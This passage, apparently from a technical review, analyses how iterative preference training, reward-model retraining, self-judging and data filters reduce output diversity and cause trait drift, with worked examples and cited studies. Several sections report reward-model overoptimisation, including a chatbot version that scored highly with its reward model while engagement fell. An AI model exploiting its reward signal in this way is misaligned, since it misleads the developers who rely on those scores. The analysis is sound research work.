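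The results show what happens under constant pressure in one direction, which favours amplification, but they give little evidence of how often real loops would apply such pressure. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users may stop preferring the newest model once a trait becomes extreme. A judge with its own standard would reward some changes and punish others.

### A single pass of preference training

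Most released models go through preference training once, on a fixed dataset. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity each training stage removed in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The "Think" model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the "Instruct" model answers directly. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's value and averaged over 15 tasks. The researchers removed the written reasoning before measuring.

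| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining | 38 | 34 |

DPO removed about a tenth of the Think model's remaining diversity but more than a third of the Instruct model's, probably because the Think model's outputs had already narrowed. Its supervised data came from only two teacher models, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range of sources. When a model gives nearly the same answer every time, DPO has few alternatives to make less likely. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO raised diversity slightly. The two models also trained on different preference pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting point.

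The effect of a round of DPO on diversity therefore depends on how diverse the model is when the round begins, so one can't estimate the total effect by multiplying the effect of one round by the number of rounds. A first round on a varied model may remove a great deal of diversity, and later rounds much less.

A third group of Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised training, DPO or a KL penalty. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This can be compatible with the ideal solution, which puts all the probability on the highest-reward answers when $\beta$ is zero, because many different answers to a mathematics problem can be correct and earn the same reward. The ideal solution doesn't change the relative probabilities of these tied answers. The models were also far from the optimum, since they solved only 50% to 61% of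 the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the Think model.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison for drift. It tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at many points during training with 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, neutral or opposing, and drift was the change in the average probability of each stance. Supervised training changed the models' stances strongly and early. On immigration, for example, training on one dataset of real conversations raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points.

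Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the models' stances less. On the three topics with detailed results for UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which fits many of the results but not all. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 27 points. PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in classic RLHF, raised it by 20.

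They attributed the small changes to the standard datasets, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly differed in style or length and rarely in stance. In the terms of the previous section, the selection differential for stance was close to zero. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supporting answers as chosen, DPO raised a Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not raise it at all. All three methods used the same pairs, so the size of the drift depended on the training method as well as on the data.

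The effect of $\beta$ in short training runs is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ kept their DPO models closer to the reference, which is the opposite of what the ideal solution implies. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss is proportional to $\beta$, so a short run with a small $\beta$ could move less even though its optimum is further away. Optimisers that rescale gradients weaken this effect. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, the runs that went furthest wrong had small values of $\beta$, as the ideal solution would suggest. Experimenters therefore have to measure how far a model has moved, because they can't infer it from $\beta$ alone.

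### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they trained on different contrasts.

| Study | Rounds of preference training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | up to four | the model's own, correct | the model's own, incorrect |
| Shen and colleagues | several | the model's own, ranked best | the model's own, ranked worst |
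| Roe and colleagues | several | from the newest model | from the original model |
| Karouzos and colleagues | one | from a fixed dataset | from a fixed dataset |
| Bhatia and colleagues | one | from a fixed dataset | from a fixed dataset |

When a model writes both answers in a pair, the contrast between them shrinks as the model's answers become less diverse. After ten rounds in the three-answer example, C has a probability of 92%, and 59% of six-answer pools contain only C. Those pools provide no usable pair, so a real training loop slows down when the ideal one would continue. The remaining pairs may differ mainly in features such as length, which training can then amplify.

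When the rejected answers come from the original model, the difference between chosen and rejected answers grows as the newest model moves away from the original. The original model keeps supplying varied answers for comparison, so the training pressure continues even after the newest model has lost its own diversity. This design can therefore produce strong amplification even if training on a fixed dataset, where the model's answers don't affect the next comparison, produces little drift. A forecast for another loop should start from the measured difference between its chosen and rejected answers in the trait of interest, and from whether that difference grows or shrinks over the first few rounds.

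## When the judge changes along with the model

Such a forecast also assumes that the judge keeps applying the same standard. The two-trait project found that even a fixed judge can favour a trait more in one round than in the next. In many loops the judge also changes, because developers retrain the reward model on the latest answers, the model judges its own answers, or users get used to what the model shows them. The model's output then influences the standard used to judge it in later rounds, and an error in that standard can shrink or grow.

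### Retraining the reward model

When developers retrain a reward model for the next round, they add new comparisons of the latest answers, labelled by people or by a stronger model in their place. Retraining can therefore correct any error that the latest answers expose. Wolf and colleagues saw this happen in their four-round loop. *Overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's score rises while the gold score stalls or falls, tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold standard. But the gains levelled off after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained in every set-up.

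An error can survive retraining even if every label is correct. Suppose answers differ only in how much they praise the user, $y$, and their true quality is $U(y) = y(4-y)$, which is highest at $y = 2$. The reward model can't fit this curve because it can learn only a straight line through zero, $r(y) = \phi y$. Retraining it on the latest answers sets the slope to $\phi = U(y)/y = 4-y$, and the language model then takes a small step towards higher reward.

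| Praise, $y$ | True quality | Slope of the reward model | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

At $y = 3$, the reward model scores the current answers correctly, so new labels reveal no error. But the reward model's slope is still positive, so the language model keeps adding praise even though quality is falling. It stops at $y = 4$, where quality has reached zero.

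Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analysed this type of failure, which they call *alignment collapse*. Let $\theta$ be the language model's weights, $\phi$ the reward model's parameters, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ the average reward minus the KL penalty. Retraining on the language model's answers changes the reward model's parameters to $\phi^*(\theta)$. The objective that takes this response into account is $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits its gradient into two parts:

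$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{standard gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

Standard training follows only the first part of the gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the steering term, is the effect of the model's answers on the next reward model. In the example, the standard gradient is $4-y$ and the steering term is $-y$. Their sum, $4-2y$, is zero at $y = 2$, so a language model that followed the full gradient would stop at the best answer.

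Gauthier and colleagues show that the steering term acts like an extra reward for each answer. It is positive if training on that answer would raise the scores that the next reward model gives overall, and negative if it would lower them. Their correction, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds this extra reward to the usual one. An exact calculation would require inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model, so they use the effect of a single training step on the answer's own score. For a reward model that learns by minimising squared error, this is proportional to

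$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2$$

The correction lowers the scores of answers that the reward model overrates and raises those of answers it underrates. Since nobody knows the true quality $U$ in practice, a second version uses the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If retraining lowered the score from 5 to 4, the correction lowers it further, on the assumption that 4 is still too high.

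The first experiment used points in a ten-dimensional space with a known best point. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples. Over 4,000 rounds, standard training approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version, which had access to the true quality, reached it. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true quality, and a larger one could improve standard training substantially. This fits the praise example, where a reward model that could also learn the height of its line would find the right slope from answers with slightly different amounts of praise.

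The language-model experiment trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight candidates and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen Llama model stood in for human labellers. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the finished models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version of FPO that used the stand-in's preferences won 440 comparisons against standard training, lost 256 and tied 121. The version without those preferences won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

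The larger gain is hard to interpret, because standard training could not use the stand-in's preferences when it chose among candidates. The other version is a fairer test, but its lead is only 41 questions, with a p-value of 0.03. Both comparisons cover finished models, so they don't show quality falling from round to round. Gauthier and colleagues also trained only the final part of the reward model, which limits the model's capacity and makes collapse more likely. Their theory assumes the reward model has a single best fit, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

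### Reward models on new batches of conversations

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger loop, in which Meta developed 15 successive versions of the language model behind a chatbot on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta added new conversations to the data, had annotators compare answers, and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far. Some annotators compared answers at the end of existing conversations, while others chatted with the model and compared its answers at each turn. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on three new batches from 2024, before and after it trained on data from each batch.

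| New batch | Existing conversations, before | After | Live chats, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

On live chats, a reward model only a month or so old did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Retraining restored its accuracy without harming its performance on older data. On the existing conversations from September, for example, the December reward model scored 74.2%, compared with 72.5% for the September one. These figures can't show how much of the drop came from changes in the chatbot, because its users and their topics may also have changed between batches.

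Version 12 is an example of overoptimisation in a released product. Its win rate over the previous version, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7% on prompts from user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In a week-long trial, engagement per active user was 2.9% lower than with the version already in use. The share of answers with emojis had also risen sharply. The developers then changed the annotation guidelines and the data, and kept each new version's win rate below 65%. Emoji use fell, and later versions increased engagement again.

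Errors can also persist through the prompts. The training prompts came from real conversations that included answers from earlier versions of the model. Nie and colleagues found that the model tended to copy flaws in its prompts. When they removed overused phrases from the prompts and the supervised training data, repetitive phrases in user conversations fell by 60%. Because the developers kept monitoring the chatbot and making such corrections, the study is weak evidence about what a loop would do without their intervention.

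### A model that judges its own answers

In *self-rewarding language models*, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the same model writes and judges the answers. The newly trained model then judges the answers for the next round of training, and a mistaken judgment can persist because no outside label contradicts it.

The simplest self-judge is the probability that the model already gives to an answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop with the reward $r_t(y) = \ln \pi_t(y)$. With a refreshed reference, the ideal solution from the previous section becomes

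$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If three answers start at 50%, 30% and 20%, the first reaches 66%, 87% and 98% after one, two and three rounds. If the original model had remained the judge, it would have reached 66%, 78% and 87%. Updating the judge therefore speeds up the loss of diversity. The most common answer gains probability even when it is wrong.

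A model may apply a different standard when it judges than when it writes, particularly if its instructions for judging contain explicit principles. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, uses this difference to explain why models can improve through reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the feedback is their own. If a vector $h$ is the model's internal representation of an answer, the log-probability of writing that answer depends on $h \cdot w$ and the judgment depends on $h \cdot v$, where the directions $w$ and $v$ do not vary with the answer. One round of preference training changes $w$ to $w + v/\beta$.

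In Young's example, true safety lies in the direction $(1, 0)$. The writing direction $w = (0.1, 0.995)$ has a cosine of 0.10 with true safety, and the judging direction $v = (0.95, 0.31)$ has a cosine of 0.95. One round at $\beta = 1$ raises the writing cosine to 0.63. If $v$ stays fixed and each round uses the latest model as the reference, the writing cosine reaches 0.92 after ten rounds but can never exceed 0.95, so the finished model keeps the judge's remaining error. The writing vector also gets longer in every round, which concentrates probability on fewer answers, so the model keeps losing diversity even after its direction has settled.

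Young adds that training may also shift $v$, because each newly trained model becomes the next judge. The judging standard could then drift, possibly in a harmful direction. Young offers no experiments on this.

Learning to judge can also change how a model writes, because the two tasks share weights. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 311 short Python problems. In both conditions, the model wrote several programs for each problem, and reinforcement learning favoured those that passed more unit tests. In one, the model also practised choosing the better of two of its programs and repairing failed ones. This practice and the main training updated the same *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The table gives the results after five rounds.

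| | Unit tests only | With extra practice |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of the programs in training, in tokens | about 180 | 95 |
| Training programs that passed | 67.2% | 65.7% |
| Programs that passed on HumanEval, a separate test | 79.6% | 77.1% |

With the extra practice, the KL divergence was 34 times as large, even though that condition had the stronger KL penalty. The average length fell from 185 tokens at the start to 86 in the sixth round. The original model had also scored 79.6% on HumanEval, so the extra practice did not help on new problems. But the difference is about four problems in a single run, so it is much weaker evidence than the changes in KL divergence and length.

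Unit tests determined the rewards in this study, not the model's own judgments. They also determined which of two programs was better in the practice comparisons, so the model's mistaken judgments could not affect the next round. The study is therefore evidence about training one set of weights on several tasks, not about self-judging in general. Even that evidence is incomplete, because no condition used separate adapters and the extra practice added training steps. The loss also weighted repair 20 times as heavily as comparison, so learning to judge may have contributed little to the drift.

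### Users who adapt to the model

Users' tastes may shift towards what a model shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this effect to the selection loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied with a fixed judge. A vector $f(x)$ of length 1 describes the features of each output, such as its topic or style, and a vector $w_t$ describes users' tastes in round $t$. The reward is $\tau\, w_t \cdot f(x)$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly tastes affect choices. Each round first updates the model by the earlier rule for mixing selected answers with reference data, with rewards based on the current tastes. It then updates the tastes:

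$$w_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,w_t + \kappa\,\bar f_{t+1}$$

Here $\bar f_{t+1}$ is the average feature vector of the new model's outputs. The mixing rate $\eta$, which is $1-\alpha$ in the earlier rule, is the share of training data that users picked from generated outputs. The adaptation rate $\kappa$ (the paper's $\beta$) is how far tastes move each round towards the model's average output. At $\kappa = 0$ they never change, and at $\kappa = 1$ they match the latest output.

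Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. Users start with a mild preference for B, whose reward is 0.2 higher. The answers have unrelated features, the pools are large, $\tau$ is 1, and all the training data is generated. The table shows the share of A.

| Rounds | Fixed tastes | $\kappa = 0.1$ | $\kappa = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 73% | 74% | 77% |
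| 5 | 60% | 73% | 89% |
| 10 | 35% | 86% | over 99% |

If users' tastes are fixed, B gradually replaces A. If their tastes adapt, the early imbalance persists because users see A, the more common answer, most often. They get used to it before selection can remove it, and A takes over. By then users prefer A, so their ratings would not show that the loop had eliminated B, the answer they originally preferred.

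Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data ($\eta = 1$), any single output can be a final state, in which the model produces nothing else and users' tastes match it. The starting point determines which output this is. Their theorem guarantees this lock-in only from starting points near the final state. For outputs with unrelated features, the guarantee requires that one output already has a share above 87.5% and that users' tastes are close to it. The example shows that lock-in can also occur from starting points further away.

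As with a fixed judge, enough reference data leads the loop to a single final state from any starting point. At $\tau = 1$, the proof requires $\eta$ to be below about 0.3%, so more than 99.7% of the data must come from the reference distribution. At $\tau = 5$, it requires $\eta$ to be below about one in ten billion. Wei and colleagues note that these bounds use worst-case constants and that larger values of $\eta$ can work in practice.

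In their main experiment, they trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds with $\tau = 5$. When they used only generated data and users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats came to dominate instead when users initially preferred them. With 90% real images, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares whichever class users initially preferred, even though $\eta$ was far above the proven limit.

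This experiment is weak evidence about adaptation, because $\kappa$ was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, the initial tastes still had 82% of the weight in $w$, so most of the effect came from selection by an almost fixed judge. Wei and colleagues report that changing $\kappa$ mainly changed how quickly tastes moved, while the lock-in remained. They cite studies in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions, but they simulated the adaptation rather than measuring it in people, so a realistic value of $\kappa$ is unknown.

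They also tested whether the choice of reference images could keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% or more of the output each when users initially preferred aeroplanes. When half the training data was real images, split equally among all classes, these four classes ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. With a mix of real images designed to favour them, they ended between 8.4% and 11.3%, even though real images made up only a third of the data.

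## Removing samples that are too similar

Developers can also protect diversity without reference data from outside the loop, by removing newly generated answers that are too similar to each other. A simple filter goes through the pool one answer at a time and drops any answer whose embedding has a cosine similarity above some limit, such as 0.9, with that of an answer it has already kept. Filtering the answers used for scoring changes only the reported result, so developers have to filter the training data to change what the next model learns.

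### One filter in two places

Suppose that a prompt offers a choice between a gamble and a sure payment. The starting model writes six answers in different words, and three of them choose the gamble. After some rounds of training, the pool contains four near-identical answers that choose the gamble and two distinct answers that choose the sure payment, so the gamble's share is 67%. If the filter keeps only one of the four near-duplicates, one answer for the gamble and two for the sure payment remain, and the gamble's share falls to 33% before any further training.

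| Answers counted | Starting model | Later round | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 50% | 67% | +17 points |
| Near-duplicates removed | 50% | 33% | −17 points |

If the experimenter filters only the answers used for measurement, the measured drift has the wrong sign. The model has become more willing to gamble, but the results show it becoming more cautious.

If the experimenter filters the training data, the model's rate of gambling does fall, because a model that reproduces the filtered pool exactly will gamble 33% of the time. The filter therefore has a selection differential of −33 points, even though risk is not one of its criteria. It removes risky answers only because they happened to share their wording. With four near-identical safe answers and two distinct risky ones, the differential would be +33 points.

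A fixed similarity limit also removes more answers as a model becomes less diverse. In the example, it removes none of the starting model's answers but half of the later ones. The distortion can therefore grow from round to round and be mistaken for a trend in the model.

### Restored spread can speed up drift

A filter that removes near-duplicates can increase drift even if it leaves the pool's average unchanged. The selection differential depends on the trait's spread within the pool times its correlation with the judge's scores, and the filter can increase the spread. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are versions of one stock answer with a risk score of 50, and the rest are split equally between scores of 20 and 80. If the filter removes enough stock answers to make the three scores equally common, the mean stays at 50, but the standard deviation rises from 13.4 to 24.5. If the judge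 keeps the best two of six answers and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with risk, the expected selection differential rises from 6.4 to 11.6 points.

The difference can build up over several rounds, because a filter that restores the spread every round prevents the usual slowdown. If the trait lowers the judge's score, the extra spread makes the trait decline faster. The filter may also change the correlation.

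The two-trait project tested this once, in a run where the pool had become uniform and the trait score had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the score then moved in the direction that the judge favoured. But adding answers also changes the pool's average. If two safe answers replace two in a pool of six risky ones, the risky share falls to 67% even when the judge picks at random. To isolate the judge's effect, an experimenter would need to compare its picks with random ones from the same mixed pool.

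### Varied pairs from a larger pool

Published methods for preserving diversity usually do more than delete near-duplicates. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) modified a loop that trained Mistral-7B to solve mathematics problems in up to six rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions to every training question. DIVE sorted these by whether the final answer was correct and formed up to five preference pairs per question. Each round continued from the previous round's model and used it as the reference model.

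DIVE adds the solutions from all earlier rounds to the pool. It first uses an outlier detector to remove solutions whose embeddings lie far from the others, because selecting for diversity alone had reduced accuracy. It then picks one solution at random and repeatedly adds whichever solution makes the selected set most diverse. The table compares the ordinary loop with DIVE at 50 solutions per question. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K problems. The diversity measures compare solutions to the same question.

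| | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, DIVE | MATH, ordinary | MATH, DIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams, correct solutions | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Distinct n-grams, incorrect solutions | 0.380 | 0.502 | 0.540 | 0.599 |
| Embedding distance, correct solutions | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Embedding distance, incorrect solutions | 0.168 | 0.224 | 0.283 | 0.326 |
| Solved at the first attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
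| Solved within 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

These results match the gains of 10% to 45% that Qin and colleagues report. With only ten solutions per question, the gains were 2% to 19%. Part of the difference arises because the baseline, the ordinary loop, became less diverse on seven of the eight measures when the number of solutions rose from 10 to 50. Extra training may have caused that loss, since a larger pool lets more questions supply all five pairs. DIVE with 50 solutions was 7% to 37% more diverse than the ordinary loop with ten.

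Each column comes from the method's most accurate round, which may differ between the methods. DIVE was also more diverse when Qin and colleagues compared the methods round by round. But the extra variety did not help the model solve more of the harder problems. Its success rate within 50 attempts on MATH fell by two percentage points.

Keeping older solutions preserved more diversity than drawing extra new ones. One version drew 10 new solutions per question each round and kept all the earlier ones, for a total of 60 over six rounds. Another used only the latest model each round, drawing 10 solutions per question, then 20, and so on up to 60, for a total of 210. The extra solutions probably helped less because a model that has stopped giving certain answers rarely produces them again, even in a large sample.

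### Choosing rare answers and rejecting common ones

Lanchantin and colleagues choose each preference pair to increase diversity. Their method uses a threshold $\rho$, a percentage of the range between the lowest and highest rewards in the pool. If rewards run from 0.10 to 0.20 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers at 0.17 or above can be chosen and those at 0.13 or below can be rejected. The chosen answer is the most unusual one in the high-reward group, and the rejected answer is the most typical one in the low-reward group. The method measures how unusual an answer is by its probability under the model, by how common its words are, or by asking another language model. At $\rho = 0$ the pairs are the same as in ordinary DPO.

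When the task was to invent a person, every valid answer had the same reward, so the method used the rarest valid answer as the chosen response and the most common as the rejected one. In a version Lanchantin and colleagues ran that generated new answers at every training step, an average of 54.1% of names, cities and occupations were distinct, compared with 8.5% for ordinary DPO under the same conditions. The paper's "45.6% more diverse" is the difference between these figures in percentage points. The reward model's average scores were about the same, at 0.141 and 0.139.

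The comparison with the original model is less clear because the researchers counted only valid answers. These made up 46% of the original model's 10,000 outputs (4,551 answers) but 99% of the outputs from the model trained with DPO on a fixed set of answers (9,925). The DPO model produced more different values per attribute, about 2,000 compared with about 1,100, but its share of distinct values was lower, at 20% compared with 24%. Since this share tends to fall as the number of answers grows, the difference does not establish that DPO reduced diversity.

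When listing keywords for a story, the method with $\rho = 30\%$ produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward score was 6.4% lower. The original model then wrote full stories from the keywords. At $\rho = 10\%$, these stories scored almost as high as those based on DPO's keywords. They used more distinct words than the DPO stories, but fewer than stories based on the original model's own keywords. At $\rho = 50\%$, the stories used the most distinct words and had the lowest score.

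Choosing rare answers can itself cause drift. Suppose that all answers are equally good and that training in effect rewards rarity, with $r_t(y) = -c\ln\pi_t(y)$, where $c$ sets the strength of the preference. With a refreshed reference, the ideal solution becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\,1-c/\beta}$$

This is the opposite of the self-rewarding loop, where the exponent was above 1. With $c/\beta = 0.5$, two answers with shares of 80% and 20% move to 67% and 33%, then to 59% and 41%. If the common answer has a trait score of 0 and the rare one 100, the model's average score rises from 20 to 41 in two rounds, although the judge has no preference for the trait. If $c/\beta$ is above 2, the shares overshoot an even split, and the overshoot grows each round.

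### Controlling for length

To counter the bias of diversity scores towards short texts, Deshpande and colleagues had a model write a five-sentence story containing three given words, then rewrite it under instructions to avoid repetition. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one, but only if the pair passed four tests. The rewrite had to

- score at least as high as the median first draft for quality
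- score higher than its own first draft for quality
- be more diverse than its own first draft
- be within five words of it in length.

Only slightly more than 3,000 of 200,000 pairs passed, and the researchers used 3,000 of them for one round of DPO. After training, the share of distinct cities among 100 people invented by Llama-3.1-8B rose from 33% to 42%, and the share of distinct occupations rose from 41% to 49%. For Olmo-2-7B, the share of distinct cities fell from 31% to 27%. The reward model's score for stories rose slightly for both Olmo models tested. For Llama, the paper reports a rise over the original model in its text but a fall from 0.1451 to 0.1405 in its results table. The trained models also wrote longer stories, even though the two answers in each pair had similar lengths.

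Deshpande and colleagues also applied Lanchantin and colleagues' method to the short stories, and the diversity of Llama's invented people ended slightly below its original level. Lanchantin and colleagues had found a large gain, but they trained and tested the model on the same prompt for inventing a person. The two results are compatible because diversity learned on one task may not carry over to another.

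### Removing prompts with uniform rewards

Developers can also filter whole prompts. *DAPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning system in which a model writes 16 answers to each mathematics problem and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Training compares each reward with the average for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the 16 rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. An answer becomes more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if negative. A prompt whose 16 answers are all correct or all incorrect provides no signal, so the developers drop such prompts and draw new ones until the batch is full. When they added this filter as the last in a series of changes, the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50.

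If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the problem passes the filter with probability $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$.

| Chance of a correct answer | Chance that the prompt stays |
|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 81% |
| 5% or 95% | 56% |
| 1% or 99% | 15% |

Suppose the model solves half of the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. The easier half makes up only 13% of the prompts that pass the filter, so accuracy is 56% on those prompts but 74.5% overall. As the model improves, it answers more prompts perfectly and the filter removes them, so accuracy on the remaining prompts understates its progress. The same can happen with a trait, because prompts on which the model always shows it no longer provide contrasting answers and drop out of the training data.

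*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for concentrating training on problems of medium difficulty, and instead draws more answers to hard problems. However, the uniform prompts that the filter drops would have taught the model nothing, because DAPO has no KL penalty. With a separate KL penalty, they would still help to hold the model near the reference. In the example, the filter raises the share of useful prompts in a batch from 57% to 100% without changing the mix among them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives more weight to rare correct answers on hard problems.

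The benefit may also depend on how long training lasts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that after accuracy peaked around step 75, training improved further without the filter than with it. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave the worse ones. This explanation does not fit DAPO's published filter, which removes whole prompts.

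Dropping uniform prompts also distorts measurements of diversity. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, the diversity of correct solutions fell by 44% on the easiest questions and by 20% on the hardest. The easiest questions are likely to have only correct answers, so a measurement that leaves out uniform prompts would miss some of the largest losses.

### Filters that remove unusual answers

Quality filters often keep the answers that most resemble a trusted reference. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied filters whose reference covers only part of the real distribution, such as the records of one hospital. Such a filter discards valid examples as errors if they differ too much from the reference. They prove that, in a Gaussian model, this eventually removes all the variance, even if each round's data is added to the earlier data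 instead of replacing it.

As with selection by a judge, accumulating data slows the loss of diversity but doesn't stop it. Suppose each round adds a batch as large as the original data, consisting of the half of the generated candidates closest to the mean. This half has 14% of the candidates' variance. In round $k$, the new batch makes up $1/(k+1)$ of all the data, so the data's variance is multiplied by $1 - 0.86/(k+1)$. After $t$ rounds, the variance is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.86}$, with about 14% of the original variance left after ten rounds and 1% after 200.

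Qiao and colleagues ran simulations with four other distributions. After 200 rounds of accumulation, the spread was between 95% and 104% of its original value without a filter and below 15% with one. Increasing the sample from 100 to 500 did not prevent the loss. Using CIFAR-10 images and skewed references, they also measured recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated images cover. After ten rounds, recall was 0.35 when they kept the images nearest to the centre of the reference, compared with 0.48 for random selection. References that combined information from ten simulated institutions raised recall to 0.57 or 0.58.

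They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news summaries and kept the outputs that best matched a reference set of technology articles. A model trained on these outputs wrote worse summaries on other topics than one trained on randomly selected outputs. This was a small test and did not measure diversity directly.

A filter with a better reference can protect against collapse. Han, Liang and colleagues (*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, 2025) trained a filter on samples labelled good or bad so that its selections would pull the model's parameters back towards values estimated from the good samples. They claim that this prevents collapse even with a constant sample size, but their proof assumes that sampling noise shrinks to zero over the rounds, which a constant sample size doesn't guarantee.

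DIVE's outlier detector carries a similar risk because a rare but correct solution can look like an outlier once most solutions follow one method. Keeping solutions from earlier rounds reduces this risk because the rare solution is then less isolated.

### Measuring drift without the filter

The size of the distortion depends on how much a filter removes and how the removed answers differ from the rest. If a filter removes a fraction $f$ of the answers, the average trait scores satisfy

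$$\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z_{\text{all}} = f\,(\bar z_{\text{kept}} - \bar z_{\text{removed}})$$

In the gambling example, half of the answers were removed and all of those were risky, so the error is 0.5 × (33 − 100) ≈ −33 points. On a 0–100 scale, removing 2% of the answers can shift the average by at most 2 points, while removing half can shift it by up to 50.

Experimenters should therefore measure drift on unfiltered answers to a fixed set of held-out prompts, with the same number of answers per prompt in every round. They can still filter the training data, since the measurement will include the filter's real effect on the model. For each round, they should also report the share of answers, pairs and prompts they removed from the training data, and the average trait score of the removed answers.

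## Leaving whole runs out when their diversity has fallen

Experimenters may also drop a whole run because its final model gives nearly the same answer every time, and then average the drift of the remaining runs. Computing a result only from the runs whose diversity stayed above a threshold is called *conditioning on survival*. Whether a run stays diverse often depends on how far and in which direction it drifted, so the surviving runs can show a drift that the full set does not.

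### A case to check by hand

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time. It writes two answers and trains on both, with no judge choosing between them, and the new model gives A and B in exactly the proportions found in those two answers.

| Answers drawn | Probability | New share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both A | 0.64 | 1 |
| One of each | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Both B | 0.04 | 0 |

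The average new share is 0.64 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.8, the same as the starting share, so there is no drift on average. Only the runs that drew one of each answer have any diversity left, and A's share is 0.5 in all of them. An experimenter who drops the collapsed runs would therefore report a drift of −0.3, although no part of the loop disfavours A. The reported average falls because A started ahead, so most of the dropped runs (64 of every 68) had collapsed onto A.

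Both averages are correct. The first, 0.8, is the best forecast for a run that has not started yet, while the second, 0.5, is the average for runs that we already know have kept both answers. Neither shows how far the collapsed runs would have drifted if something had preserved their diversity. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change the loop, for example by adding reference data.

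Leaving out runs whose diversity has fallen can bias the average drift. The bias is a selection differential, as with a judge's picks, but here it is the average over the runs kept minus the average over all runs. It is zero only if a run's drift is uncorrelated with whether the run is kept.

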